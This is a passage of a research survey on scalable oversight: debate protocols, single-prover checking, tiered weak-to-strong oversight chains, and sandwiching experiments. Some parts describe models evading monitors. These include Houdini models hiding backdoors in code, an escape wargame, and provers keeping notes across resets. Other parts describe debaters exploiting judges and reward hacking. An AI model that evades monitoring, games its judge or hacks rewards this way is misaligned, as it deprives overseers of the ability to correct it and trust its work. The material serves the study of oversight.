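Beth Barnes, who had worked on the 2020 experiments, was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think the result showed much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem in practice. She objected that the original definition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. The corrected definition allows these arguments, but debate no longer helps with them. If a system is safe only when 20 conditions all hold, and each condition depends on 20 others in the same way, ρ is 20 at every level and debate saves no work over checking every leaf. Many safety arguments have this form, because a single failure can cause harm.

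Barnes also said that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from the 2020 work. She would like a protocol that accepts a long, fragile argument when the debaters understand its subject well enough to notice a flaw. Irving agreed that the new result didn't settle how often obfuscated arguments come up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the difficult claims may fall into two groups. The first is mathematical claims, which depend on every step and which debaters could give to a proof checker such as Lean. The second is claims that rest on a lot of noisy evidence, for which they could use prover-estimator debate. The two groups leave out claims that depend on every step but that no computer can check, such as many legal arguments.

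### Choosing what to check at random

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol that covers the same stable arguments. At each level, Alice splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses if he is right. If he doesn't object, he picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues with that one until a person answers the last question.

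Bob uses *fractional block sensitivity* to work out how sensitive the argument is and how often to pick each subclaim. Each subclaim has a weight of zero or more, and every set of errors that would overturn Alice's conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total for all the subclaims is the sensitivity, ρ, which is the same ρ as in the definition of stability. Using the weights that give this smallest total, Bob picks each subclaim with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting her errors would overturn it, so those errors have a total weight of at least 1, and Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

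This explains the figures in the earlier example of a majority of 99 papers. If Alice counts 66 supporting papers, 17 errors would overturn the majority, so each paper has a weight of 1/17. The sensitivity is 66/17, or about 4, so Bob has a one-in-four chance of catching a lie with a random check. If she counts only 50, each paper has a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 50, so Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure.

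The weights can also differ. Suppose Alice again counts 66 supporting papers, but the claim requires both a majority of the 99 papers and one genuine data set. The data set alone has a weight of 1, so Bob checks it about one time in five and each paper about one time in 83.

The difference grows quickly with depth. A tree that splits 99 ways at each of three levels has 99³ = 970,299 leaves. If the sensitivity is 4 at each level, a single debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/4³ = 1/64, and about 190 debates catch it 95 per cent of the time. Each debate needs one human answer, as does the doubly-efficient debate described earlier, but the latter requires Alice to write out the whole tree.

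However, repeating the debate relies more heavily on the oracle assumption. With a perfect judge, an honest Alice wins every time, so one loss proves that she lied. But if the judge errs in 1 per cent of debates, an honest Alice has about an 85 per cent chance of losing at least one of 190. The overseer would then have to compare her loss rate with the judge's error rate.

Prover-estimator debate's guarantee holds only on average, and only for a Bob who has adapted to Alice. Li and colleagues' guarantee holds for each question and for any strategy Alice might use. Honesty is therefore the best strategy for both debaters whatever the other does, which should make training easier. However, Alice loses with a true claim if her only arguments for it are too sensitive. Li and colleagues think this is reasonable because people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on many uncertain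 judgements all being right.

### Human judgement as a black box

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if its only information about human judgement comes from answers to questions. Suppose every split in a tree has sensitivity at least ρ and every leaf asks a different question. A questioner who asks m of these questions has an advantage of at most m/ρᵈ in distinguishing a true conclusion from a false one. When ρᵈ is 64, the questioner must ask more than 50 questions to be right 90 per cent of the time. This holds even if Bob is honest and the questioner can see the whole tree.

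For any method of choosing questions, there is a set of leaf answers that the method is unlikely to query but that would reverse the conclusion if changed. The proof changes only those answers, so the errors are likely to go unnoticed. This is possible because nothing in the model connects one human answer to another.

Real human answers are connected. For example, people who overlook a statistical mistake in one study usually overlook it in others. If a protocol could use such regularities, a lie in one place might show up elsewhere. The theorem IP = PSPACE is a precedent from complexity theory. It shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a weak checker of anything in PSPACE, but only if the checker can examine how the computation works. Li and colleagues think this is unlikely to carry over to people, because someone would essentially have to "read the code" of human judgement.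 They conclude that further progress will require another way to relax the black-box assumption.

Chen and colleagues show how much structure can help by considering an oracle whose answers are the values of a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. If the prover must present its answers as such a polynomial, a lie about one answer makes nearly all the other values wrong, so one check at a random point will almost certainly expose it. This works even for computations in which every answer matters. However, the random point may not correspond to any real question. A formula can extend a database to such points, but a person can't say what their judgement would be there. Chen and colleagues propose looking for similar results for oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn,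 which might be closer to human judgement.

### One prover instead of two debaters

Chen and colleagues mainly aim to do without the second debater. They object that debate needs two equally capable AI systems, at least one of which argues for the truth. This requirement may not be met just when oversight matters most, because an overseer may have no trustworthy AI system. Their protocols use one prover and work if the computation is ε-robust as defined earlier, meaning that a small share of wrong answers can't change its result.

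In the simplest version, the prover carries out the whole plan, records every question and answer, and sends the overseer a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record. The fingerprint prevents the prover from changing the record later. The prover then gives a short proof that this record leads to the claimed result. The overseer picks entries at random and asks a person whether the answers are right. As explained earlier, about 1/ε checks have a good chance of finding a lie, however long the plan is.

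The fingerprint is safe only against a prover that can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is safe against a prover with unlimited computing power, but when questions form chains, each depending on the answer to the one before, the number of checks grows with the length of the chains. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) avoids both limitations by saving the prover's state, as Irving proposed for Bob's copy Cliff. The overseer asks about one entry, resets the prover to the saved state and asks about another. Each reset erases the prover's record of earlier questions, so it can't use them to adapt its later answers.

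Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on computations with up to 67 million oracle calls, and the overseer needed about 76 calls. The oracle was a program that recognises handwritten digits, so the test doesn't show how the protocol would work with human judgement. The protocol also fails if the prover can store notes that survive the reset, which would be a risk for an AI agent with access to files or the internet.

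None of this helps with fragile arguments. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-prover method works for all computations that use an oracle. If the result depends on every oracle answer being right, the overseer has to check them all. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) adds a limit that applies even to robust computations when the checking procedure is public and uses no randomness. This fits the intuition that a prover who knows which answers the overseer will check can lie about the others.

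A single prover also has to carry out the whole plan, so the method cannot work when the form that humans can judge is too long for any AI system to produce. Debaters split questions step by step to avoid this. The overseer must have the plan at the start, which prevents the prover from choosing a misleading split but excludes tasks that nobody knows how to do. Chen and colleagues list such tasks as an open problem.

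### What each protocol assumes about the debaters

The protocols need different things from the two sides:

| Protocol | What an honest Alice must do | What Bob must be like | What the argument must be like | Human answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | Write out every step | Able to repeat every step | Short enough to write out in full | One, if people always answer alike |
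| Prover-estimator debate | Answer every subclaim | Able to work out whatever Alice can | Stable, with few subclaims per split | One per debate, over roughly ρᵈ debates |
| Li and colleagues' protocol | Answer every subclaim | Able to follow a rule for picking subclaims | Sensitivity of at most ρ at each split | One per debate, over roughly ρᵈ debates |
| Chen and colleagues' simplest protocol | Carry out the whole plan | No Bob | Planned in advance and ε-robust | About 1/ε |

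A reader asked Irving what happens in prover-estimator debate if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes both have the same heuristics, for example because they are copies of the same model. He thought Alice shouldn't be able to hide a flaw from a similar Bob who can see her reasoning or the material she is working from. If Alice is a much stronger or very different model, the guarantee fails. According to Irving, any result of this kind needs some version of the rule "B knows what A knows".

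Suppose Alice put the fault in the program herself, and Bob still says that each function has a 99 per cent chance of working. Alice picks the faulty function, says that his estimate is too high, and earns 0.99 when a person checks it. The protocol rewards her for Bob's errors, so she wins by revealing a fault in the program she was defending. In the proof, Bob can avoid this because he may consult Alice's strategy as often as he likes, which gives him access to anything she can work out. A developer who chose Bob from a different model family, hoping he would make different mistakes, would lose this protection.

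Li and colleagues' protocol can catch a lie without Alice and Bob having equal knowledge. Bob picks subclaims at random, with weights based on the structure of the argument, so it doesn't matter whether Alice knows where the flaw is. A simple program could replace Bob if it could calculate the weights. But everyone must agree at the start on how the answers to subclaims determine the answer to the main claim, and people must be able to recognise when a proposed split is valid. If Alice can propose a split that looks valid but isn't, the random checks may find only true subclaims.

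Prover-estimator debate also has a weakness when human answers are wrong. Charlie Steiner, another reader, imagined people who consider any claim with a negative tone improbable. Alice words the subclaims, so she can lead the debate to questions on which these people contradict themselves. Bob then loses whether he predicts their answers, which makes his estimates inconsistent, or keeps his estimates consistent, which makes him disagree with the person in the last round. Irving agreed that this was a big issue and referred to his work on systematic errors, in which Bob may overwrite a limited share of the human answers.

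## Chains of oversight in which weaker models judge stronger ones

In a debate, the two debaters can be copies of one model, but the judge may be much weaker. The gap grows with each generation if the debaters improve but the judges stay the same. Developers who use tiered oversight try to keep the gap small by having each overseer supervise a model only slightly more capable than itself. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's scheme, expresses the hope that a system whose learned parts all come from such a process will stay *aligned*, meaning that it acts in its user's interests.

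### The induction

The case for these chains is an argument by induction, which starts from one case and shows that each case leads to the next. It has four premises:

1. The first overseer is competent and benign.
2. A competent, benign overseer who has help can supervise a slightly more capable model.
3. Training gives that model the qualities the overseer was trying to reward.
4. The new model can then help to supervise the next one.

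The start of a chain is the easiest part to check, because developers can test a person or an existing model on questions with known answers. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argued that developers hadn't yet run into the real difficulty, because people could still read a model's transcript and judge whether something had gone wrong. This made problems fixable, but it also meant nobody had tried a chain in the conditions that call for one. When a system is smarter than its overseers, its problems may be too subtle for people to notice, which leaves them without known answers to test against.

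Defenders of the induction often cite the 2022 experiments of Bowman and colleagues, in which people helped by a chatbot did better than the people or the chatbot alone. Critics reply that people and the chatbots of that time were good at different things, and that a person adds less once the model is better at everything.

In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong objects that a system's good behaviour depends on how much it can do. His examples include a spam filter that is aligned as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages, and a box-moving program that behaves well as long as it can't plan more than 16 moves ahead. Armstrong concludes that developers should ask whether the next model will be aligned on the new tasks they give it, not whether each model passes its alignment on to the next.

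A flaw can also be harmless early in the chain and disastrous later. Suppose the models give no weight to energy use, and each uses ten times as much as the one before. If the first uses one watt, nobody has reason to object, but the model ten generations later uses ten gigawatts, roughly the output of ten nuclear reactors.

Christiano replied that an "aligned" model, as he uses the word, must do more than behave well now. It must also assess more capable models in a way that keeps them aligned, including in their ability to assess their own successors. Armstrong accepted that the induction works with this definition but found it much less intuitive, because people would have to make sure the first model had a property that covers all its successors. He thought most definitions of alignment would either not carry over from one model to the next, carry over but be too narrow to make a system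 safe, or already contain everything people want, in which case the chain adds nothing.

One reader answered that this is plausible for models that pursue a fixed goal, but that early models in the chain need not pursue one. A model might want to help people, know that it doesn't yet know how, and ask them when it is unsure. It could pass this habit on through many generations before any model had a full account of what people want. This would avoid Armstrong's three outcomes, but it depends on the model recognising when to ask. Wei Dai doubted that a tree of limited delegates could do that.

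Skill at overseeing may also fail to carry over from one level to the next. An overseer that has learned to catch invented facts may not notice flattery, and neither skill is much use for judging whether a new drug is safe. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Christiano conceded that the difficulties Yudkowsky had raised were all legitimate. He argued that other approaches to alignment face them too, which is a reason to keep working on the scheme but not evidence that the induction holds.

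### How success multiplies along a chain

Even if the premises usually hold at each step, a long chain can fail because the chances of success multiply. If alignment has a 98 per cent chance of surviving each step, it has only a 49 per cent chance of surviving 35 steps. Developers could make each step safer by making it smaller, but then they would need more steps.

Engels and colleagues worked out this trade-off in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treat oversight as a game between a *Guard*, the overseer, and a *Houdini*, a usually more capable model that tries to evade oversight. Each player has an Elo rating, the measure of skill used in chess. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability

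p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

With equal ratings the Guard wins half the time, and with a rating 400 points lower it wins one game in eleven.

A model's rating in a particular game can differ from its general ability, which the researchers measured using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They assume that a model's rating in the game stays flat below some level of general ability, because the model can't play at all, then rises in a straight line until the model plays as well as possible, and is flat after that. They checked this with a counting game in which players take turns adding between one and four to a total, and the first to reach 21 wins. Programs written by various models roughly followed the predicted pattern.

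To model a chain, they divide the gap in general ability, Δ, into n equal steps. The first Guard plays a Houdini that is Δ/n points more capable, a Guard at that Houdini's level plays the next one, and so on. The chain succeeds only if the Guard wins every game. The calculation is simplest when one extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. Suppose a Guard has an advantage of a points over a Houdini of equal general ability, because catching a trick is easier than getting away with one. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is then

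[1 / (1 + 10^((Δ/n − a)/400))]ⁿ.

With a gap of 800 points and an advantage of 600, this gives:

| Tiers | Chance of success at each tier | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 2 | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 4 | 90.9% | 68.3% |
| 5 | 92.6% | 68.2% |
| 20 | 96.2% | 45.8% |

Splitting the capability gap into smaller steps helps a great deal at first. But a Guard sometimes loses even to a Houdini of its own level, so each extra step adds some risk, however small the step is.

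The best number of tiers has a simple formula when the Guard's advantage is very large. The chance of failure at each tier is then close to 10^((Δ/n − a)/400), and the chain's chance of failure is about n times this. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives

n = Δ ln(10)/400,

or about one tier for every 174 points. For a gap of 800 points this is 4.6, which agrees with the table. If the Guard has no advantage at all, a single tier is best. With a gap of 400 points, one tier succeeds 9.1 per cent of the time and two tiers only 5.8 per cent. A chain therefore helps only if overseeing is easier than evading oversight for models of equal ability.

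Engels and colleagues then measured how the two ratings change with general ability in four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them. In Debate, a judge reads three rounds of argument and picks a side. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malicious function in a program, and the Guard inspects the code. In Wargames, an AI system at a fictional company tries to escape while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates what happens.

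More capable models were better Guards in all four games, although the improvement in Backdoor Code was slight. More capable Houdinis did no better in Debate or Wargames, but in Backdoor Code Houdinis improved faster with capability than Guards did, mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Guards were no less likely to notice a working backdoor when a more capable model had written it.

From these measurements, the researchers calculated the chance of success for a gap of 400 points in general ability, using the best number of tiers for each game. It was 51.7 per cent for Debate, 13.5 per cent for Mafia, 10.0 per cent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent for Wargames, and it fell with larger gaps. The Debate figure is only slightly above the 50 per cent a judge would get by tossing a coin.

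These percentages are not forecasts for real systems. Researchers told the models to be deceptive, and a model that deceives for its own reasons may behave differently. The backdoors were also often obvious to people, and the experiments tested only single games. The calculation assumes that a Houdini defeated by a Guard becomes a trustworthy Guard for the next tier, so the third and fourth premises of the induction are true by assumption. The formula also treats the tiers as independent. If every tier has the same blind spot, one kind of backdoor could get through all of them.

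Developers would also have to succeed again with each new generation of systems. If every attempt had a 5 per cent chance of a permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control would fall below one half after 14 attempts.

Hubinger expects the gap between successive models to grow because he thinks AI capabilities are growing exponentially. Another researcher replied that Elo-style ratings of the best models have risen at a steady rate, so by this measure the gap isn't growing. Even with a constant gap, the chance of a failure somewhere in the chain grows with each added tier.

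### Weak judges of code and puzzles

The results for Debate show how often a judge picked the right side, but not whether hearing the debate helped. Earlier experiments found the clearest benefits when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see. In that situation, debate may help just by passing on information. But a weak overseer may have all the material and still be unable to judge it.

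*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested judges in this second situation. A strong model wrote a solution and argued for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also ruled after hearing only the first model, which is called *consultancy*. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test, and a program could check every solution.

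The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that approves everything therefore gets a low score. The table gives the difference that debate made compared with consultancy:

| Debaters | Judge | Problems | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
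| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points. Where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected correct ones about as often as before. This matters for training because a model rewarded for wrong solutions learns to produce more of them.

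Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often repeated the critic's opinion without testing it. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of cases without a critic but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. The study can't show whether a better critic or a judge that checks would be enough alone, because the five pairings had either both or neither.

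One common argument for oversight is that checking a solution is easier than finding one. Checking was easier for the strong model in all five pairings, including those where debate didn't help, which casts doubt on this argument. A judge benefits only if the critic knows something the judge doesn't and the judge can use it.

Further rounds of argument rarely changed the verdict. Judges who saw only the opening statements agreed with those who saw the full debate in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. In the pairings that improved, the judge scored within three points of the critic, so the quality of the verdict depended largely on the critic. These critics had no incentive to mislead the judge, and critics that did would be a much harder test.

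### Weak judges of facts

The October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues also found mixed results for model judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of statements about scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement before each debate and again afterwards.

Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85 to 90.40 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.26 to 78.95 per cent, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). Accuracy for three other proprietary models changed by about three points or less, and none of these changes was significant. The clearest harm was to Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, whose accuracy fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, about what it would have achieved by guessing between the two statements.

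Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best with a moderate gap in ability between judge and debaters. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability to learn from them, and Gemma too weak to follow them. However, the researchers didn't deliberately vary the gap, and the results for the people in the study don't fit this explanation. They were presumably the furthest behind, yet they gained 16 points.

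People also had more room to improve than the models. Few knew the topics, and the researchers had arranged for about half to start with a mistaken general belief, while the models' training data probably included many of the facts. A single adviser, who argued for one statement whether or not it was true, didn't help people. Their accuracy went from 51.25 to 48.75 per cent.

To compare the models with misinformed people, the study instructed some model judges to start from a false belief. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 13 per cent of the time before the debate and 8 per cent afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4 to 20 per cent. These results may partly reflect obedience, since the instructions also told the models to argue from that belief and to revise it if they heard good reasons.

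Letting several judges talk to each other didn't reliably help. In groups of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 26 per cent of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it just 18 per cent of the time. When the three had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent. Discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent in groups of seven that mixed different models, but these groups also had varied personas, so the gain may not have come from mixing models. For people, a simple vote after the debate worked best, and weighting each vote by the voter's confidence raised the group's accuracy from 45.83 to 65.28 per cent.

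### Letting the experts settle it

If a judge can't follow an argument between experts, an overseer might ask the experts to settle it themselves. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) paired two models that had independently given different answers to a hard multiple-choice question. The models looked for the *crux*, the premise or step that explained their disagreement, and after each exchange either could adopt the other's answer. After at most five turns, a weaker model read the transcript and gave the final answer.

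The test used 620 disputed questions on which one of the two experts was right. Averaged over two pairs of experts, two weak judges and three sets of questions, accuracy was as follows:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two experts who never see each other's arguments | 57.0% |
| Collaborative resolution | 62.1% |

Collaboration beat debate in ten of the twelve combinations, but the comparison omits the simpler policy of always accepting the answer of the more accurate expert in each pair. That expert was right 64.6 per cent of the time on average before any discussion, so an overseer who knew which expert was better could have slightly outperformed the collaborative method this way.

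The method also leaves the judge with little to do. The experts agreed in at least 96 per cent of cases, and when they did, GPT-4o-mini as judge gave the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. When both experts agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap", the judge almost never corrected it. The researchers assume that the experts are honest and reason reliably. An overseer who uses this method therefore no longer needs a competent judge, but must make the oracle assumption about the experts the judge was supposed to supervise.

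Collaboration may be the better choice when the judge is very weak. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, collaboration beat debate by an average of 6.3 points for the weakest judges, while debate led by about three points for stronger ones. Hearing both sides helps a judge that can check the arguments, but a judge that can't check them is choosing almost at random.

### What a strong model learns from a weak supervisor

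Good verdicts help only if training turns them into good behaviour, which is the third premise of the induction. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published an early test of training on verdicts from a weaker model. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a model at about GPT-4's level learned only from the labels of a model at about GPT-2's level, yet made up a substantial part of the difference in performance between them. This result, called *weak-to-strong generalisation*, was surprising because training rewarded the strong model for matching the weak model's labels, including the wrong ones.

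Later theory explains this in terms of which errors the student can copy. Suppose caffeine raises exam marks by exactly two points in each of four groups of students, and a weak supervisor estimates the effects as 1, 3, 2 and 4 points. The supervisor's mean squared error is 1.5. If the student model can learn only a single number for all four groups, it will learn the average estimate, 2.5, and its mean squared error will be 0.25. A student model that can learn a separate number for each group will copy all four estimates and have the same mean squared error as its supervisor, 1.5.

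The *misfit* is the difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's labels. In this example its mean square is 1.25, which is also the amount by which the student improves on its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the general relation:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε),

where ε is a residual that vanishes in the ideal case. In other words, the student does better the less it is able to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. As the same paper points out, proofs of this kind often assume that the student is capable of representing the right answer, and they don't explain why a larger student usually does better. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) adds that they typically don't guarantee that ordinary training methods will find such a student.

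Developers can also stop training early, before the student has learned the supervisor's errors, or use *regularisation*, which discourages complicated solutions. Both work in the example if the scattered errors are harder to learn than the common pattern. Neither corrects the average estimate, which is half a point too high. If this student labelled data for the next model in the chain, it would pass on 2.5, and no later student could discover from the labels that the answer was 2.

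A more accurate supervisor can therefore be worse to learn from. One that estimated 3 for every group would have a mean squared error of only 1, but the student would copy the whole error. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proves more generally, for simple students that learn from several supervisors, that if developers decide how much to trust each supervisor without considering which errors the student will inherit, the student's error can be arbitrarily many times the lowest achievable error. An overseer choosing models for the next tier would need to know what kinds of mistakes they make as well as how many.

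The student in these experiments also has no influence over which answers the supervisor labels. A model that trains by trial and error does have this influence, and it may find answers that its judge wrongly accepts, as Wang's small model did with school mathematics. Carro and colleagues mention two experiments from 2026 in which researchers trained models through debate. In one, training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, debate led to less *reward hacking* (earning rewards without doing the intended task) than ordinary training on a model's ratings. These results are encouraging for a single link in the chain, but neither experiment used the trained model to supervise a stronger one.

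### When a model can replace a human delegate

Even after a debate, people in the study by Carro and colleagues were right only about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for GPT-5.2. For factual questions that a model has probably seen in training, an overseer who wants correct answers should usually choose the model over people. This is riskier when the model may have started with a false belief. When the researchers instructed GPT-5.2 to hold one, debate lowered its accuracy from 17 to 6 per cent.

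The case for using a model is strongest when the task has an independent test of success. Anthropic described such a task on its Alignment Science Blog in August 2026, in which copies of Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature for ways to correct specific faults in AI models, such as deception, and then tried them. Anthropic considers this comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark measures whether a fix works, so the result doesn't depend on a person noticing the delegate's mistakes. The delegate can be wrong many times without doing much harm, provided that the benchmark tests for the right thing.

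Other subtasks, such as deciding whether a flaw in a study is "clear", have no such test because human judgement is itself the standard. A model can replace the person on these subtasks only by predicting their answers. Someone has to check a sample of those predictions against the person's real answers, and the sample has to include the questions that come up in training, not just ordinary ones.

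Replacing people with models also changes the mistakes an overseer has to look for. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that AI agents are likely to make errors unlike human ones, which are harder for human reviewers to catch. Shared weights, data and training methods may also lead many agents to make the same error. This is especially dangerous in a chain, where each model helps train the next. A person is slower and often less accurate than the model they would replace, but may notice a mistake that every model in the chain has inherited.

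## How a delegate's competence can be measured and argued for

An overseer who uses a delegate's answers without checking them needs some reason to think they are good enough. Testing a delegate is easy on questions with an answer key, but scalable oversight is for questions without one. Any evidence of competence therefore has to come from questions someone can mark and carry over to the rest.

### Sandwiching

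Researchers can imitate this situation by choosing overseers who don't know the answers to questions that other people can answer. Ajeya Cotra proposed a design of this kind, called *sandwiching*, in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues tested it the following year. The model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts. Once the non-experts are satisfied with the result, the experts assess it. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without asking a doctor or reading the medical literature, and doctors then assess the advice.

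If the doctors find faults, the researchers improve the method and try again. They want a method that works the first time, before any expert has seen the result, because experts will not be able to evaluate the work of a system that outperforms all of them.

Bowman and colleagues used answer keys in place of experts and let people talk to the model but not retrain it. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on specialist subjects. Others came from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long, and people had only five minutes for each of these, too little to read the story. The percentages of right answers were as follows:

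| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Vote of four people with the model | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best result alone. However, only four people worked on each set of questions. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group who scored too well without help to count as a non-expert (84 and 89 per cent). They also showed participants the right answer after every question, which wouldn't be possible in real oversight.

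The participants' confidence matters more to the oracle assumption than their average score. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, their combined vote had the highest possible confidence, 99 per cent, but it was right on only 81 per cent of these. If an overseer had accepted only those 84 answers, about one in five of them would still have been wrong.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses the design. A user works with a model on a requirements document but lacks the software expertise to say exactly what they want, and an expert sees the document only at the end. The paper measures success by how close the user comes to what an expert supervisor would have achieved.

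### What the non-experts already knew

The 2022 result doesn't show that people caught the model's mistakes. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations and found that, on MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. Each extra message was associated with 7 per cent lower odds of being right. If people had succeeded by cross-examining the model, longer conversations should have helped. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. The correlation doesn't prove this, because hard questions may take longer to discuss.

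A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could raise scores. With four options per question, someone who knows 43 per cent of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 57 per cent, as the participants did alone. If they instead accept the answers of a model that is right 57 per cent of the time whenever they don't know, their score becomes 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75 per cent, which is what participants scored with the model. This assumes that the model does as well on questions the person can't answer as on the rest. If it does, participants could have made the whole gain on MMLU without noticing any of the model's mistakes.

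This advantage disappears once a model knows everything its overseer knows. The explanation also applies only to MMLU. Recchia and colleagues found no link between longer conversations and wrong answers on QuALITY, where people couldn't already know the story.

### Two experiments on confirmation bias

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer alone. Each question had two options and was about contract law, evidence law, medicine or Lojban, an artificial language.

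In the preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people online and gave each four questions, exactly three of which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had answered correctly. Participants chose an answer, discussed the question with the model and could then change their answers. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both options.

Accuracy was about 55 per cent before the discussion. It rose to 69 per cent for people who hadn't read the arguments and 73 per cent for those who had, but the model alone scored 75 per cent. People who hadn't read the arguments would have done significantly better by copying the model. The arguments helped on questions the model had got wrong. Participants reached the right answer in 72 of these 192 cases. In 20 of the 72, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants had got it to contradict itself,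 pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. Participants would find fewer contradictions in a more consistent model.

The main experiment gave people more time and better tools. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4 and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its actual accuracy was 75 per cent. Half of the freelancers also received a checklist that GPT-4 had written for each question.

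People with the list were right 73 per cent of the time and people without it 74 per cent, which is not a significant difference. The two groups did about 1,700 hours of research in total, but both scored slightly below the 75 per cent they would have got by accepting every answer. On average, the research made them more confident in the model's answer even when that answer was wrong. A second wave of 39 people, who earned an extra $15 for each right answer, showed the same pattern.

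Several participants said they trusted the answer more because they had found nothing against it. This can be reasonable. Suppose research never contradicts a right answer and exposes a wrong one a fifth of the time. Someone who starts out 75 per cent confident should rise to 79 per cent after finding no contradiction and drop to zero after finding one. Their average confidence in *wrong* answers should therefore fall to about 63 per cent. In the experiment it rose, which suggests that people gave too much weight to details that fitted the answer, or found misleading information. The lists didn't help much either. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, experts judged that only 39 per cent of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

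Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73 per cent. Two of them scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 others. Ten people are too few to establish much, but an overseer could easily test whether delegates do better when they answer before seeing the system's answer.

Recchia and colleagues warn that their results provide little evidence about stronger protocols or expert judges. Carro and colleagues later found that debate helped people, but they compared it with an adviser who might argue for either side. A harder comparison is *open consultancy*, in which the model argues for the answer it prefers. Someone who always agrees with such an adviser is exactly as accurate as the model, so a protocol has to beat the model's accuracy to show that the human judge adds anything. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which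 a protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

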